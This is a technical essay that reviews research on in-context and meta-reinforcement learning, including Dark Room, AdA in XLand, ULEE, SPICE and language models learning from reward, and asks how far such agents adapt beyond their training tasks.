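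Some of those who replied accepted the point about Dark Room but doubted how much it mattered. One asked what the experiment implied about how well transformers could be trained to learn from reward in context, since later work would move on to harder tasks. Marks answered that the context was the obstacle, because an agent in a large, highly random environment needs far more experience than a few trials and loses whatever drops out of its context. He expected abilities gained in context to be negligible compared with those gained by changing weights, and he repeated the forecast about two years later. Another reader, by contrast, thought it would be no surprise if sequence models could imitate a crude learner, since they can imitate many kinds of agent.

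A third asked why a transformer trained on whole learning histories did not also copy their slow beginnings. He suggested that repeating a successful run might be so easy a rule that the transformer came to rely on it. Laskin and colleagues explain the speed differently. The algorithm behind the dark-room histories ran 100 actors at once, and each actor's record shows rapid progress because the actor benefited from the experience of the other 99. In a further test with a single actor, they kept only every tenth trial from the histories, and the transformer again learned faster than the agent it imitated. So the transformer's speed is not good evidence for either side.

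### The 2020 dispute over spontaneous learning

Much the same disagreement had arisen two years earlier over recurrent networks. Matt Botvinick, who directed neuroscience research at DeepMind, said in an interview that his group had trained a network by reward on a series of related tasks and found that a second learning algorithm had emerged inside it without their intending it. He thought this would happen whenever a system had a memory, was trained by reinforcement learning, and met a sequence of similar tasks. Adam Scholl published notes on the interview and on a 2018 paper by the group, and took the finding as tentative evidence that training tends strongly to produce mesa-optimizers.

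Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that basic theory already predicted the result. The best policy for a bandit has to depend on history, and reinforcement learning usually finds policies close to the best one, at least on problems this simple. Shah was willing to call the outcome a learning algorithm, but he objected to readers changing their minds about risk because of it, since good behaviour on a bandit is not evidence about whether the network is carrying out a search.

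Scholl answered that Botvinick's co-authors knew machine learning well and still seemed surprised. He added that the RL² researchers had also written about a separate learning algorithm inside their network, and he pointed to the two-step task, in which the network's choices looked like those of a learner that plans ahead. Shah accepted that the researchers' surprise was some evidence against his claim that the result was obvious, but he did not think it made the result more informative.

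In a related exchange, a sceptic proposed a rule much like the one Marks later described. To choose between two pictures, a network could pick whichever had given the best reward in the last ten steps and choose at random one time in ten. The reply was that trained networks keep track of more than which picture did best recently. Ortega and colleagues, and later Mikulik and colleagues, found that the networks' memory holds something close to the running totals that a Bayes-optimal player would use.

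The difference affects behaviour. Suppose an arm has paid on 8 of 10 pulls and then fails once, and the other arm is untried. A player who stays after a win and switches after a loss will switch to the untried arm. A Bayesian player who started by treating all payout rates as equally likely lowers the first arm's estimate from 9/12 = 0.75 to 9/13 ≈ 0.69. That is still well above the untried arm's estimate of 0.5, so this player will normally stay unless there is a lot to gain from exploring.

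This reply eliminates the crudest rules, but it does not show that a network can learn anything outside its family of tasks, since keeping perfect totals for two arms is still a method for only two arms. Another participant in the 2020 discussion distinguished recognising a familiar environment from gaining new abilities, and counted bandits as recognition. He admitted that there is no sharp line between the two, because a system can also do well on tasks that lie between the ones it knows.

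Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post from an AI safety company, reached a conclusion close to Shah's by a different argument. It argued that reinforcement learning normally meets the conditions for learning within an episode. Even a single maze amounts to many tasks if the agent starts from random positions or sometimes acts at random. An agent with no internal memory can also store information in its environment, as a walker does by marking trees. If Conjecture is right, we should expect some kind of adaptation in almost every agent, so finding it in another one is informative only if the experiment also measures how far the adaptation extends.

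### How many training tasks it takes

We can measure this by varying the number of training tasks and seeing when a network stops memorising them individually. Laskin and colleagues did this on a small scale with Key-to-Door. Transformers trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not improve on the test tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved a little, and the best results came from training on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks, or 18% and 37% of all possible tasks. So networks do not learn even a simple rule when there are few enough training tasks to memorise.

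Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied the change in a setting where they could calculate what a memoriser and a generaliser would each do. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. The transformer saw up to 16 examples, each with an input **x** and an output *y* equal to **w** · **x** plus noise, and had to predict the next output. The training data contained only *M* different values of **w**, and the transformer was tested on new ones.

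A memoriser treats the *M* training tasks as the only possibilities. It averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,\mathbf{w}^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j \big(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j\big)^2$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. This method is Bayes-optimal for the training data, so it has the lowest possible training error. The generaliser is ridge regression, a standard line-fitting method that also pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. Ridge regression is optimal when **w** can take any value and its values follow a bell curve.

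A one-dimensional example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the training tasks had slopes of 1 and 3, the new task has a slope of 2.5, and σ² is 0.25. After one example with *x* = 1 and *y* = 2.5, the memoriser estimates 2.96 and ridge regression estimates 2.0. After ten such examples, the added evidence has moved the memoriser's estimate further from the true slope, to 3.00, while ridge regression's estimate has reached 2.44 and is still approaching 2.5.

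With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser, performing very well on tasks it had seen and poorly on new ones. As *M* grew, it moved towards ridge regression. More examples of the same tasks made it more like the memoriser until *M* reached a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, they made it more like ridge regression, even though the list of training tasks was still finite and the memoriser would still have had a lower training error. At 32,768 tasks, the transformer had seen each task roughly 3,900 times, so it had ample opportunity to memorise them.

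This result qualifies the theory that training produces a Bayesian learner whose prior is the training distribution. Raventós and colleagues found that the transformer could solve new tasks because it departed from that ideal. It also did better on new tasks than a memoriser with a blurred record of the training tasks, even when the blur was tuned as well as possible. The cause was probably that network training favours simpler solutions. Adding a penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but made the model somewhat less accurate. Enlarging a small transformer raised the threshold, presumably because a bigger network can memorise more tasks.

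The threshold also rose slowly as the tasks became more complicated. It was about 16,000 tasks for lists of 8 numbers, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. A transformer therefore does not need to see most of the possible tasks. However, ridge regression is a narrow rule that can find any straight-line relation but no curved ones, so above the threshold the transformer had learned a method for new instances of a single kind of task.

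A later paper, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), reports the same shift from memorising to generalising as the variety of training tasks increases. The shift was consistent across settings that included linear regression and predicting draws from urns. But training on many tasks is not enough if they are all alike. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), each task was a direction in space, and the training tasks all lay within some angle of a central direction. The test tasks pointed almost exactly the other way. Transformers succeeded on them only when the training angle reached about 120 degrees, whatever the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, that range covers three-quarters of all directions.

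Networks trained on sufficiently varied tasks can nonetheless succeed on tasks that had zero probability of appearing in training. The theory in the previous section gave no guarantee for such tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves this success is possible in a simplified model where the tasks share a hidden low-dimensional structure, and reports the same pattern in a GPT-2-style transformer. However, all of these tasks had the same form as the training tasks.

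Varied tasks are hard to supply in reinforcement learning because each one needs its own environment. *Vintix* (2025) describes a model trained for in-context reinforcement learning on 87 control tasks, most of them in simulated robotics. The model improved by trial and error on certain new tasks, but it could not yet handle significantly different ones. It did no better than chance at picking objects out of a bin and worse than chance with a kettle. Its 87 training tasks are far fewer than the 1,212 that worked best in a toy room, though the counts are not directly comparable because a robotics task is far more complex than one defined by a cell in a grid.

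More variety may not always help either. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) followed agents through a succession of new task distributions. A little variety in early training helped them learn later distributions, but a lot hindered them. These agents' weights kept changing, so the study leaves open whether the same is true of in-context learning.

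### Tests that a simple rule cannot pass

The other way to tell a narrow rule from general learning is to choose better test tasks. The tasks have to meet two requirements, and an experiment can easily meet one but not the other.

First, the agent must need its history to do the task. Researchers often test adaptation by randomizing the physics of a simulated world, for instance by changing the weight of a robot's limbs between episodes. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, show that this may not test adaptation at all. In their example, a hidden wind keeps pushing an agent on a grid in one direction. After a while the agent will usually be near the downwind wall, so its position reveals the wind's direction. A program with no memory could use that position to predict the next move almost as well as one that had worked out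 the wind from experience.

They measure what is left to infer with a quantity called predictive headroom. It is the average improvement in predicting the next state *s′* if someone reveals the hidden setting θ to a predictor that already knows the current state *s* and action *a*:

$$\text{headroom} = I(\theta;\, s' \mid s, a)$$

When the wind was most variable, the hidden setting was worth 0.871 on this measure if Smirnov and colleagues weighted every position and every wind equally. Its value fell to 0.620 at the positions the agent visited, because walls block the wind, and to 0.077 after they allowed for what those positions revealed. In a second environment, actions failed at a hidden rate. Headroom was low there because the rate itself had little effect on what happened next, and the value was only 0.062 to begin with.

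In the first environment, moving the agent to a random position every two steps, with the wind unchanged, raised the headroom from 0.078 to 0.723. These resets destroy the evidence stored in the agent's position, but they also change which positions it visits. In another environment, resetting position but not velocity had little effect, because velocity preserved the evidence.

Smirnov and colleagues used agents that acted at random and looked only one step ahead, so a trained agent would need to be measured separately. Their measure also ignores reward, which is the only thing the hidden goal in Dark Room affects. But Laskin and colleagues had a similar concern when they chose their environments, and they avoided Atari games partly because an agent can often tell from the screen which game it is playing. Dark Room avoids this problem because the coordinates at the start of a trial are the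 same wherever the goal is.

It fails the second requirement, that no simple rule should be enough. An experimenter can check this by writing down the simplest rule that would succeed in training and then changing the task so that the rule no longer works. The table applies this check to Marks's rule.

| Change to Dark Room at test time | An agent that returns to its last success | An agent that can learn the new task |
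|---|---|---|
| The goal is in a new cell | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The goal moves two cells to the right after every success | Keeps going to an empty cell | Notices the pattern and goes to the next cell in the series |
| The actions for left and right are swapped | Walks the wrong way | Relearns the controls from its coordinates |
| A box pays only if the agent has first collected a key, and the key pays nothing | Goes straight back to the box and gets nothing | Works out that the key has to come first |

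Only the first row resembles the published test. The last is a version of the one Marks proposed.

If a system passed any of the other three tests without having trained on similar changes, that would be strong evidence of something broader than the rule. Failure would be harder to interpret. A Bayesian learner trained only on fixed goals would treat a moving goal as impossible, so it could fail the test in the second row despite learning perfectly within its prior. A network that had never observed a key might fail the test in the last row because it had not learned to process that input.

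Developers also cannot settle the question by adding moving goals and swapped controls to the training tasks. The network might then pass the test by recognising which familiar change it was facing, so the experimenter would have to invent another change that training had left out.

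## How far beyond their training tasks do meta-trained agents adapt?

DeepMind tested adaptation in a world far more varied than a dark room with a hidden goal. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called AdA, short for Adaptive Agent. Its training was much like that of RL², with one to six trials in each episode, and differed mainly in the supply of tasks.

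### A world with hidden rules

AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world that it sees through first-person images. The world contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and walls in three colours. Each task combines a terrain with a game, which consists of a goal, such as holding a black cube, and a set of production rules. AdA receives a description of the goal as input and earns reward for as long as it meets the goal.

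A production rule replaces objects with new ones when a condition holds. For example, when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The environment can hide a whole rule, one of the objects in it, or the relation between the objects. In the last case, the environment shows AdA that the rule involves a sphere and a cube, but not whether they have to touch.

A program generates each game by picking a goal and adding a chain of one to four rules that leads to the objects the goal requires. It then adds up to ten irrelevant objects, along with dead-end rules that can use up the objects the agent needs. An agent that set off every reaction it found would often make the task impossible. But everything returns to its starting place when a new trial begins, so a mistake in one trial can provide useful information for the next.

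The goals and rules allow at least 10⁴⁰ different games. Bauer and colleagues combined 500,000 of these games with 50,000 terrains to make 25 billion tasks. That total overstates the variety of the rules because it counts each game once per terrain, but 500,000 games is still far more than the number of tasks at which Raventós and colleagues' transformers stopped memorising.

### Wrong Pair Disappears, trial by trial

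For the final tests, the researchers wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand, which they called probe tasks. In one of them, Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube, and the other destroys the objects needed to make it. The terrain blocks much of the view and has drops that the player cannot climb back up.

Bauer and colleagues recorded an episode of three 20-second trials:

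1. In the first trial, AdA has no experience of the task. It tries a combination of objects, reaches a dead end and scores 0.
2. In the second trial, the objects are back in place, and the record of the failure is still in AdA's context. AdA finds the combination that produces the black cube, picks the cube up and scores 13.
3. In the third trial, AdA already has a working solution. It gathers the right objects by a more efficient route, so it holds the cube for longer and scores 16.

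This is one episode, and AdA's behaviour varies from run to run. But Bauer and colleagues saw the same progression from experiment to success to refinement in many of the probe tasks. With eight trials, AdA's average score on Wrong Pair Disappears came close to that of a copy fine-tuned on the probe tasks.

Sam Marks's rule for Dark Room, "return to the last success", cannot explain AdA's second trial, because AdA had not yet succeeded. A longer rule, "avoid combinations that failed and repeat ones that worked", might explain it. That rule would be useful in any world where objects react with one another, so it is much broader than a rule for finding a cell in a grid.

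Bauer and colleagues also wrote four tasks, called Same Signature, that AdA cannot tell apart at the start. According to the project's website, all four have the same world, objects and number of hidden rules. In one task, the player has to bring together two objects of the same colour. In another, it has to trigger three rules, and in a third, two of the three rules are dead ends. In the fourth, it has to destroy a black sphere before making a yellow cube, or the two will destroy each other. An agent can choose the right behaviour for each task only by using its history, so these tasks meet the first requirement for a test of adaptation.

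### Results on held-out tasks

The main test used 1,000 tasks from the same generator as the training tasks. Bauer and colleagues excluded any test task whose combination of goal and rules appeared in the training pool. They scored AdA on each task relative to a copy that they had trained further on the test tasks, so a score of 1 means AdA earned as much reward as that copy.

AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the test tasks. It scored above 0.8 on 40% of them in its first trial and on 72% when it had 13 trials. The gain was larger on the harder tasks, and AdA's 20th-percentile score across all tasks rose from 0.04 to 0.61. Even with 13 trials, it scored 0.8 or less on 28% of the tasks, although they came from the generator it had trained on.

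To compare AdA with people, Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 players, who practised on 23 other tasks before attempting the 30 probe tasks. People can't clear their memory of a task, so each player attempted each task only once, with a set number of trials (one, two, three, five or eight). AdA and the players both scored higher with more trials, and AdA's scores usually rose at least as steeply. Because the players reported a lag in the controls, the researchers also rescaled AdA's scores and the players' scores, each to its own range. This allows a fairer comparison of how quickly each improves, but it removes any difference in how well they play.

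The speed also depends on earlier experience. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play at the game's normal speed. The human players had practised for far less time in XLand, but they had spent their lives handling real objects.

One result suggests that AdA could have explored better. AdA is given the number of trials in advance, yet its first-trial score was the same whether it had one trial or eight. In Wang and colleagues' bandit with an informative eleventh arm, by contrast, the trained network gave up reward on its first pull to gain information. Bauer and colleagues suggest that AdA's behaviour may be the best policy for XLand, or that their training discouraged giving up early reward because it rewarded every trial and gave later rewards less weight.

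### What the adaptation depended on

Bauer and colleagues also trained versions of AdA with one part changed, and the type of memory made a large difference. A plain recurrent network of the same size failed to adapt, although such networks had been enough for bandits and small mazes. Adding attention, which gave the network access to stored moments from its past, recovered most of the performance of the full system's transformer.

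AdA's performance also depended on which tasks it trained on. Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent much. Bauer and colleagues' best curriculum kept an archive of tasks on which AdA seemed to have the most room to improve, and replaced them as it got better. AdA performed much better with this curriculum than with randomly selected tasks, both in the first trial and in later ones.

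Across transformers of 6 million to 265 million parameters, larger networks did better, especially on difficult tasks and with more trials. But the largest did worse than a much smaller one unless it began by copying the smaller network's policy. At equal total computation, performance peaked at about 57 million parameters, though the researchers suspected that inefficient code had put the larger networks at a disadvantage.

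Enlarging the training pool from 200 million to 25 billion tasks improved scores on held-out tasks, and the larger of two networks gained more. Varied terrain mattered too. When every task took place in an empty room, performance fell as networks grew beyond 42 million parameters, whereas with varied terrain it kept rising up to at least 75 million.

The length of training episodes also limited adaptation. Agents trained on episodes of up to six trials stopped improving after 13 trials. Agents trained on up to 24 trials with a longer memory could keep improving through episodes of more than half an hour. Bauer and colleagues take this as evidence that AdA combines information from many trials, since a strategy based only on the previous trial would not benefit from these changes.

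### The Spacer Tool failure

In a probe task called Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects close together. Lifting either object or touching it with the player's body destroys it, so the player has to push them together with a third object. Human players managed this, but AdA did not. Bauer and colleagues note that using one object as a tool to move another is extremely rare in XLand, where the vast majority of tasks require lifting.

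An expert human then controlled AdA's body for the first trial to show it how to solve the task, while AdA received the images, actions and rewards in its context as usual. AdA still failed when it took over.

A similar demonstration worked well in another task, where the player has to choose between two paths, with the goal, a yellow cube, to the right and a black cube to the left. AdA tended to go left for several trials without reward, apparently because of a habit from training, but went right reliably after one demonstration. It already had the skill to reach the yellow cube and only needed to be shown which way to go, whereas in Spacer Tool it seems to have lacked the necessary skill.

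AdA also failed after a demonstration in Transform to Transport. Here again the player must bring two objects together without lifting or touching them. This time the solution is to trigger a rule that turns one object into something safe to carry, move it, and use another rule to turn it back. AdA's training had included transforming and carrying objects, which are both ordinary activities in XLand, but it could not combine them to solve this task.

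Bauer and colleagues suggest that both tasks may be too far from the training distribution. That is plausible, but novelty may not be the only cause, because the copy of AdA they trained further on the probe tasks also failed both. These tasks give reward only at the end of a delicate sequence of movements, so an agent that never completes the sequence has no success to learn from. Demonstrations also generally helped less on tasks with long solutions. When a solution needed three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of them.

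The failures show that an agent can adapt quickly to a thousand held-out tasks and still not adapt at all to a task that people find manageable. The human players may have had more relevant experience, since anyone who has used a stick to reach something under a sofa has solved a version of Spacer Tool.

### How new were AdA's tasks?

XLand has 12 kinds of object, counting each combination of shape and colour, and so only 78 possible pairs. Almost any single reaction in a test task must therefore have appeared in many of the 500,000 training games. The test excluded exact copies of training games, but a test game could still differ from a training game by only one rule or one colour.

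| Degree of novelty | Test | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instance | 1,000 generated tasks | The terrain and the exact set of goal and rules | AdA improved on over 80% |
| New combination, close to training | Wrong Pair Disappears | A hand-written arrangement of familiar kinds of rule | AdA solved it and then refined its solution |
| New combination, far from training | Transform to Transport | Changing an object in order to carry it | AdA failed, even after a demonstration |
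| On the border of a new mechanism | Spacer Tool | Using one object to move another | AdA failed, even after a demonstration |
| New mechanism | None | | |

Spacer Tool is a borderline case. XLand's physics always allowed one object to push another, so AdA probably saw collisions during training, but it had almost never needed to cause one on purpose. Every hidden rule in the tests came from the same small language of conditions and products, so none introduced a clearly new kind of cause and effect, and AdA had trouble even within that limit.

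### Training on self-set goals

DeepMind's generator supplied AdA's goals and rewards. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) introduces ULEE, a method that removes these from training and trains the agent on goals that the system sets for itself. It works in a simpler version of XLand, a flat 13 × 13 grid where the agent sees only a 5 × 5 area. The agent never receives a description of the goal and has to discover it from the rewards. This is closer to finding an unseen opportunity than AdA's situation was, because nobody tells a system that an opportunity exists.

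Training repeats four steps:

1. A search agent explores a new environment and collects possible goals from the situations it reaches. By default, a goal is a particular count of each kind of object in the grid.
2. A second network predicts how difficult each goal would be for the main agent after it had had time to adapt.
3. The system picks a goal of intermediate difficulty at random.
4. The main agent trains on this goal by meta-reinforcement learning, over an episode of several trials.

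The search agent earns more reward for finding goals that are harder for the main agent, so the goals keep up with the main agent's progress. Difficulty depends on the last *K* of the *H* trials in an episode:

$$d(g) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{successes in the last } K \text{ trials}}{K}\right]$$

If an agent fails at first but reaches a goal in seven of its last ten trials, the goal's estimated difficulty is 0.3. ULEE accepts goals with an estimated difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. When Pappalardo measured difficulty by the agent's immediate performance instead, the agent learned less, and the gap was larger on harder benchmarks.

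For the main tests, Pappalardo trained the agent on 90% of a million combinations of goals, rules and starting objects, with the goals removed, and tested it on the other 100,000. "Unseen" therefore means that the rules were new draws from the generator used in training and that the goals were not part of the agent's training. Within 20 trials, the agent reached more than twice as many goals as either random behaviour or DIAYN, an earlier method for learning skills without external rewards. Its average reward rose up to threefold over 30 trials.

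But in two of the three benchmarks, the agent earned nothing on 60% of the tasks. Some of these tasks were hard for reasons other than novelty. When Pappalardo trained agents directly on 2,048 of the held-out tasks, with real rewards and up to a billion steps, no method solved 80% of them in the two harder benchmarks.

Pappalardo also tested the agent on a set of standard grid tasks with different layouts. After 20 trials of adaptation, the agent averaged 0.75 on a task that required unlocking a door and 0.68 on one that also required picking up an object, compared with 0.03 and 0.00 for random behaviour. On the largest of three rooms with a locked door and a key, the agent scored only 0.11, and the scores varied widely between training runs.

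These successes depended on ULEE's definition of a goal. A version that defined a goal as an exact arrangement of the grid, including the agent's own position, scored 0.02 and 0.00 on the two unlocking tasks, no better than random behaviour. This is probably because an agent can often reach a new arrangement just by walking, whereas changing the number of objects requires interacting with them. Although the agent set its own goals, it was still limited by its training distribution, which depended partly on how the developer defined a goal.

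### Building the update into the program

AdA and ULEE both had to learn how to use their experience, but developers can instead program this into an agent. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior* (Berkes, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SPICE. The method is meant to address a weakness of imitation methods such as DPT, which perform badly when trained on bad actions.

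SPICE has a transformer with several output layers, each of which estimates how much reward every action will bring. Their average serves as a prior estimate, and their disagreement shows how uncertain it is. A formula outside the network then combines this prior with the results in the context. For a bandit, the estimate for arm *a* is

$$m_a = \frac{N_a\,\mu_a + n_a\,\hat{r}_a}{N_a + n_a}$$

where μ is the prior estimate, *n* is the number of times the agent has pulled the arm, and *r̂* is the average reward from those pulls. *N* measures the network's confidence, expressed as a number of imaginary pulls. SPICE adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and chooses the arm with the highest total.

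Suppose the network's prior estimate of an arm's average reward is 0.8, with the weight of four pulls, but the true average is 0.2. After four pulls that average 0.2, the estimate is 0.5, and after 36 it is 0.26. The mistaken prior's influence shrinks because its weight stays at four pulls while the evidence grows.

Berkes and colleagues proved that SPICE's expected regret over *K* pulls is at most a term that grows with the logarithm of *K*, plus a constant and

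$$\sum_{a} 4N_a\,\lvert\mu_a - \mu_a^{\text{true}}\rvert$$

with the sum running over every arm except the best one. In the example, the mistaken arm adds at most 4 × 4 × 0.6 = 9.6 to this bound, whether the agent plays for a thousand pulls or a million. The bound for DPT, by contrast, fails when a test task had zero weight in training. SPICE avoids this problem because its update formula is valid for any payout rates. A confident prior that badly underrates the best arm can still delay its discovery for a long time, and Berkes and colleagues acknowledge that a systematically wrong prior can slow early adaptation.

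A similar result can be proved for tasks with several steps, but the proof assumes that the value estimates SPICE computes from its context are correct on average. This is a strong assumption, because those estimates can rely on the network's own predictions about later steps, which may be wrong in an unfamiliar task.

The unseen tasks in these experiments differed only modestly from the training tasks. Berkes and colleagues tested SPICE on 200 bandits with five arms and 500 pulls each, after training it on data that labeled random arms as correct. SPICE did nearly as well as a standard bandit algorithm, while DPT's final regret was about a hundred times as large. They also used a 10 × 10 dark room with goals held out from training. The training data came from random wandering, with the last action taken as the label. SPICE quickly learned to collect reward, while DPT earned almost none.

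In the tests by Berkes and colleagues, the held-out goals differed from the training goals only in which cell they occupied, so each test was a new instance of the same task. They nonetheless describe these goals as out of distribution and as a fundamental shift in the reward function. DPT's failure on these tests is also weak evidence about how agents handle novelty, because nobody would expect a method that imitates labels to learn much from uninformative ones.

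Other recent work on poor training data has the same emphasis. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* proposes training one transformer to estimate how good the recorded actions were, so that a second transformer can give more weight to the better ones when it imitates them. *HVAC-SPICE* applies a version of SPICE to heating and cooling systems and aims to work across buildings and climates without retraining for each building. These methods address an important practical problem, but controlling a new building is still another instance of a familiar task.

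SPICE's guarantee comes from a human decision about what form a task can take. The bandit formula assumes that each arm has a fixed average reward. If pulling one arm changed another arm's average, the formula would keep including old rewards that no longer reflected the current one. A built-in learning rule can therefore handle every task that shares one mechanism and still be wrong about a task with a new mechanism.

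### Would broader training be enough?

An optimist could reply that AdA's failures only show that its training was too narrow. On this view, the real world reuses a limited number of causes, so a system with broad enough training would already know most of them. Most new situations would then be new combinations of known causes, and the system would hardly ever need to discover a new mechanism.

Some of the evidence supports this reply. AdA improved when its task pool grew, and ULEE was still improving after five billion steps of training. The human players' success at Spacer Tool also supports it, if they succeeded because they had used tools elsewhere.

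However, this reply holds only if knowing the parts is enough, and Transform to Transport is a counterexample. ULEE's zero scores also suggest that it isn't, since the rules in its main tests came from the training generator. An agent may have to find several correct steps in order before it receives any reward, and each additional step multiplies the number of sequences it might try. Knowing that a situation is a new combination of familiar parts is therefore weak evidence that an agent will solve it.

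Adding tasks from the same generator also does little to prepare agents for rare situations. Suppose one XLand task in a million required a tool. A pool of 25 billion tasks would contain 25,000 such tasks, but solving them all would raise the average training reward by at most a millionth of the maximum reward for a single task. A larger pool would not change that limit.

A Bayes-optimal agent could learn to use tools when needed even if only about one in a million tasks required them. If each failure of the usual methods were ten times as likely in a tool task as in an ordinary one, six failures would make the odds that the current task required a tool about even, and the agent would then try one. But ordinary training gives an agent very little incentive to learn this behavior, because tool tasks are so rare. A curriculum could train the agent on rare tasks more often, provided that the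 agent sometimes made enough progress on them for the curriculum to select them.

Breadth therefore has to mean variety of the right kind, as the experiments on directions in space also suggested.

The optimist's reply also risks becoming untestable, because its defenders can explain any success by saying that the agent combined familiar parts and any failure by saying that a part was missing. Testing it would require listing the parts in advance and controlling which ones the agent had met. In XLand, an experimenter could train two otherwise identical agents, one with no tasks that require tools and the other with a few thousand simple ones, then test both on Spacer Tool. If only the second agent succeeded, that would support the claim that broad training lets an agent treat a new mechanism as a new combination of familiar parts. If both failed, the difficulty would be in combining the parts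 or carrying out the movements.

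## Can language models learn by trial and error when nobody states the objective?

AdA and ULEE learned in worlds that their developers built to train them. Language models were instead trained on text about an enormous range of tasks, which may supply the familiar parts that AdA lacked. But predicting text does not require a model to try something, fail and try something else. Researchers first tested whether language models could learn from a stated reward, and later whether they could also infer an unstated goal.

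### Learning from a stated reward

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) turns five text-classification problems into contextual bandits, where the player sees some information before each choice and no choice affects which situation comes next. In one of them, Banking77, the model reads a bank customer's question, picks one of 77 categories and is told only whether it was right, not which category was correct. The question, the guess and the feedback can then go into the context for later questions.

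Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, started at 6.2% accuracy on held-out questions and reached 72.2%. Across the five problems, accuracy rose by about 29 to 74 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by about 29 to 68 for Qwen. When the researchers removed the verdicts or reversed them all, accuracy barely improved, so seeing many bank questions was not enough. They also replaced the category names with meaningless labels so that the models could not guess a category from its name. Llama's accuracy still rose from 0.8% to 27.6% on a problem with 150 categories, and again it did not improve without verdicts.

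However, these models learned mainly from their successes. The simplest method, which kept every guess in the context, failed. The methods that worked best deleted the wrong guesses, so the model saw only correctly labelled examples. A program outside the model had already separated the good results from the bad. The model still had to make guesses varied enough to be right sometimes. The researchers encouraged this variety either by sampling its answers more randomly or by showing it a different random tenth of its past successes each time.

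In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same problem many times. Before each attempt, they added all its earlier answers, including the failures, and their scores to the prompt. They tested this on the Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With this method, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems at least once in 50 attempts. Independent attempts solved 49%, and two methods in which the model criticises its own work in words, Self-Refine and Reflexion, solved 47% and 44%. GPT-4.1 also produced the scores, by rating how likely each step was to lead to 24, so the gain did not depend on an outside judge.

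In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the environment supplied the scores, and the method did about 20% better than the alternatives. Performance dropped when Song and colleagues set every score to zero or kept only the last three attempts. Asking for a different answer each time, without scores, did significantly worse even when only the best answer so far counted, so the benefit did not come just from producing many answers.

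The most telling test asked the model to write the abstracts of research papers published after its training had ended. The score measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the model's version. It kept rising over 200 attempts, while the scores of the other methods soon levelled off. The model could not have memorised these abstracts, so the scores must have given it information it lacked.

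The paper's claim that the method consistently beats the alternatives is too strong. With a smaller model, Phi-4, the method only tied with Reflexion on two mathematics competitions and lost narrowly to Self-Refine at creative writing. With Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, Self-Refine solved 83% of the problems from one of the competitions, while the new method solved 80%.

### Training a model to explore

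In both studies, the researchers had to encourage the model to explore. Monea and colleagues used randomness. Song and colleagues got their best result by alternating between telling the model to try something different and telling it to give the best answer possible, although it still reached 84% when it could choose between the two instructions.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues had already reported the weakness in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), using simple bandit problems. According to Monea and colleagues, most of the results were negative, and the prompting strategy that worked could not extend beyond such problems.

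Ordinary reinforcement learning does not fix this, because it gives no credit for a failed attempt that reveals something useful. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, therefore applied meta-reinforcement learning to a language model, in a method called LaMer. The model gets up to three trials at each task. After a failed trial, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which stays in its context for the next one. The training credit for an action at step *t* of trial *n* is

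$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where *g* is the reward that follows within a single trial and γ is usually 0.6. Suppose a success is worth 1, and ignore the smaller discount for delays within a trial. A failed first trial earns a credit of 0.6 if the second trial succeeds, or 0.36 if success comes only on the third. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give it nothing in either case.

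Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), MineSweeper, and WebShop (a simulated shopping site). They compared LaMer with ordinary reinforcement learning methods that used the same number of attempts per weight update. The table shows the strongest of these ordinary methods.

| Environment | Ordinary training, first trial | LaMer, first trial | Ordinary training, within three trials | LaMer, within three trials |
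|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

Within three trials, LaMer led by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on WebShop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) It was behind on two of the three on the first trial, as we should expect from a model that uses early attempts partly to gather information. The untrained model gained little from writing reflections. It solved 12% of the Sokoban puzzles within three trials, and even fewer of the other tasks. After training, the model scored 22 points higher on Sokoban and 11 higher on MineSweeper with reflections alone than with the full record of past moves.

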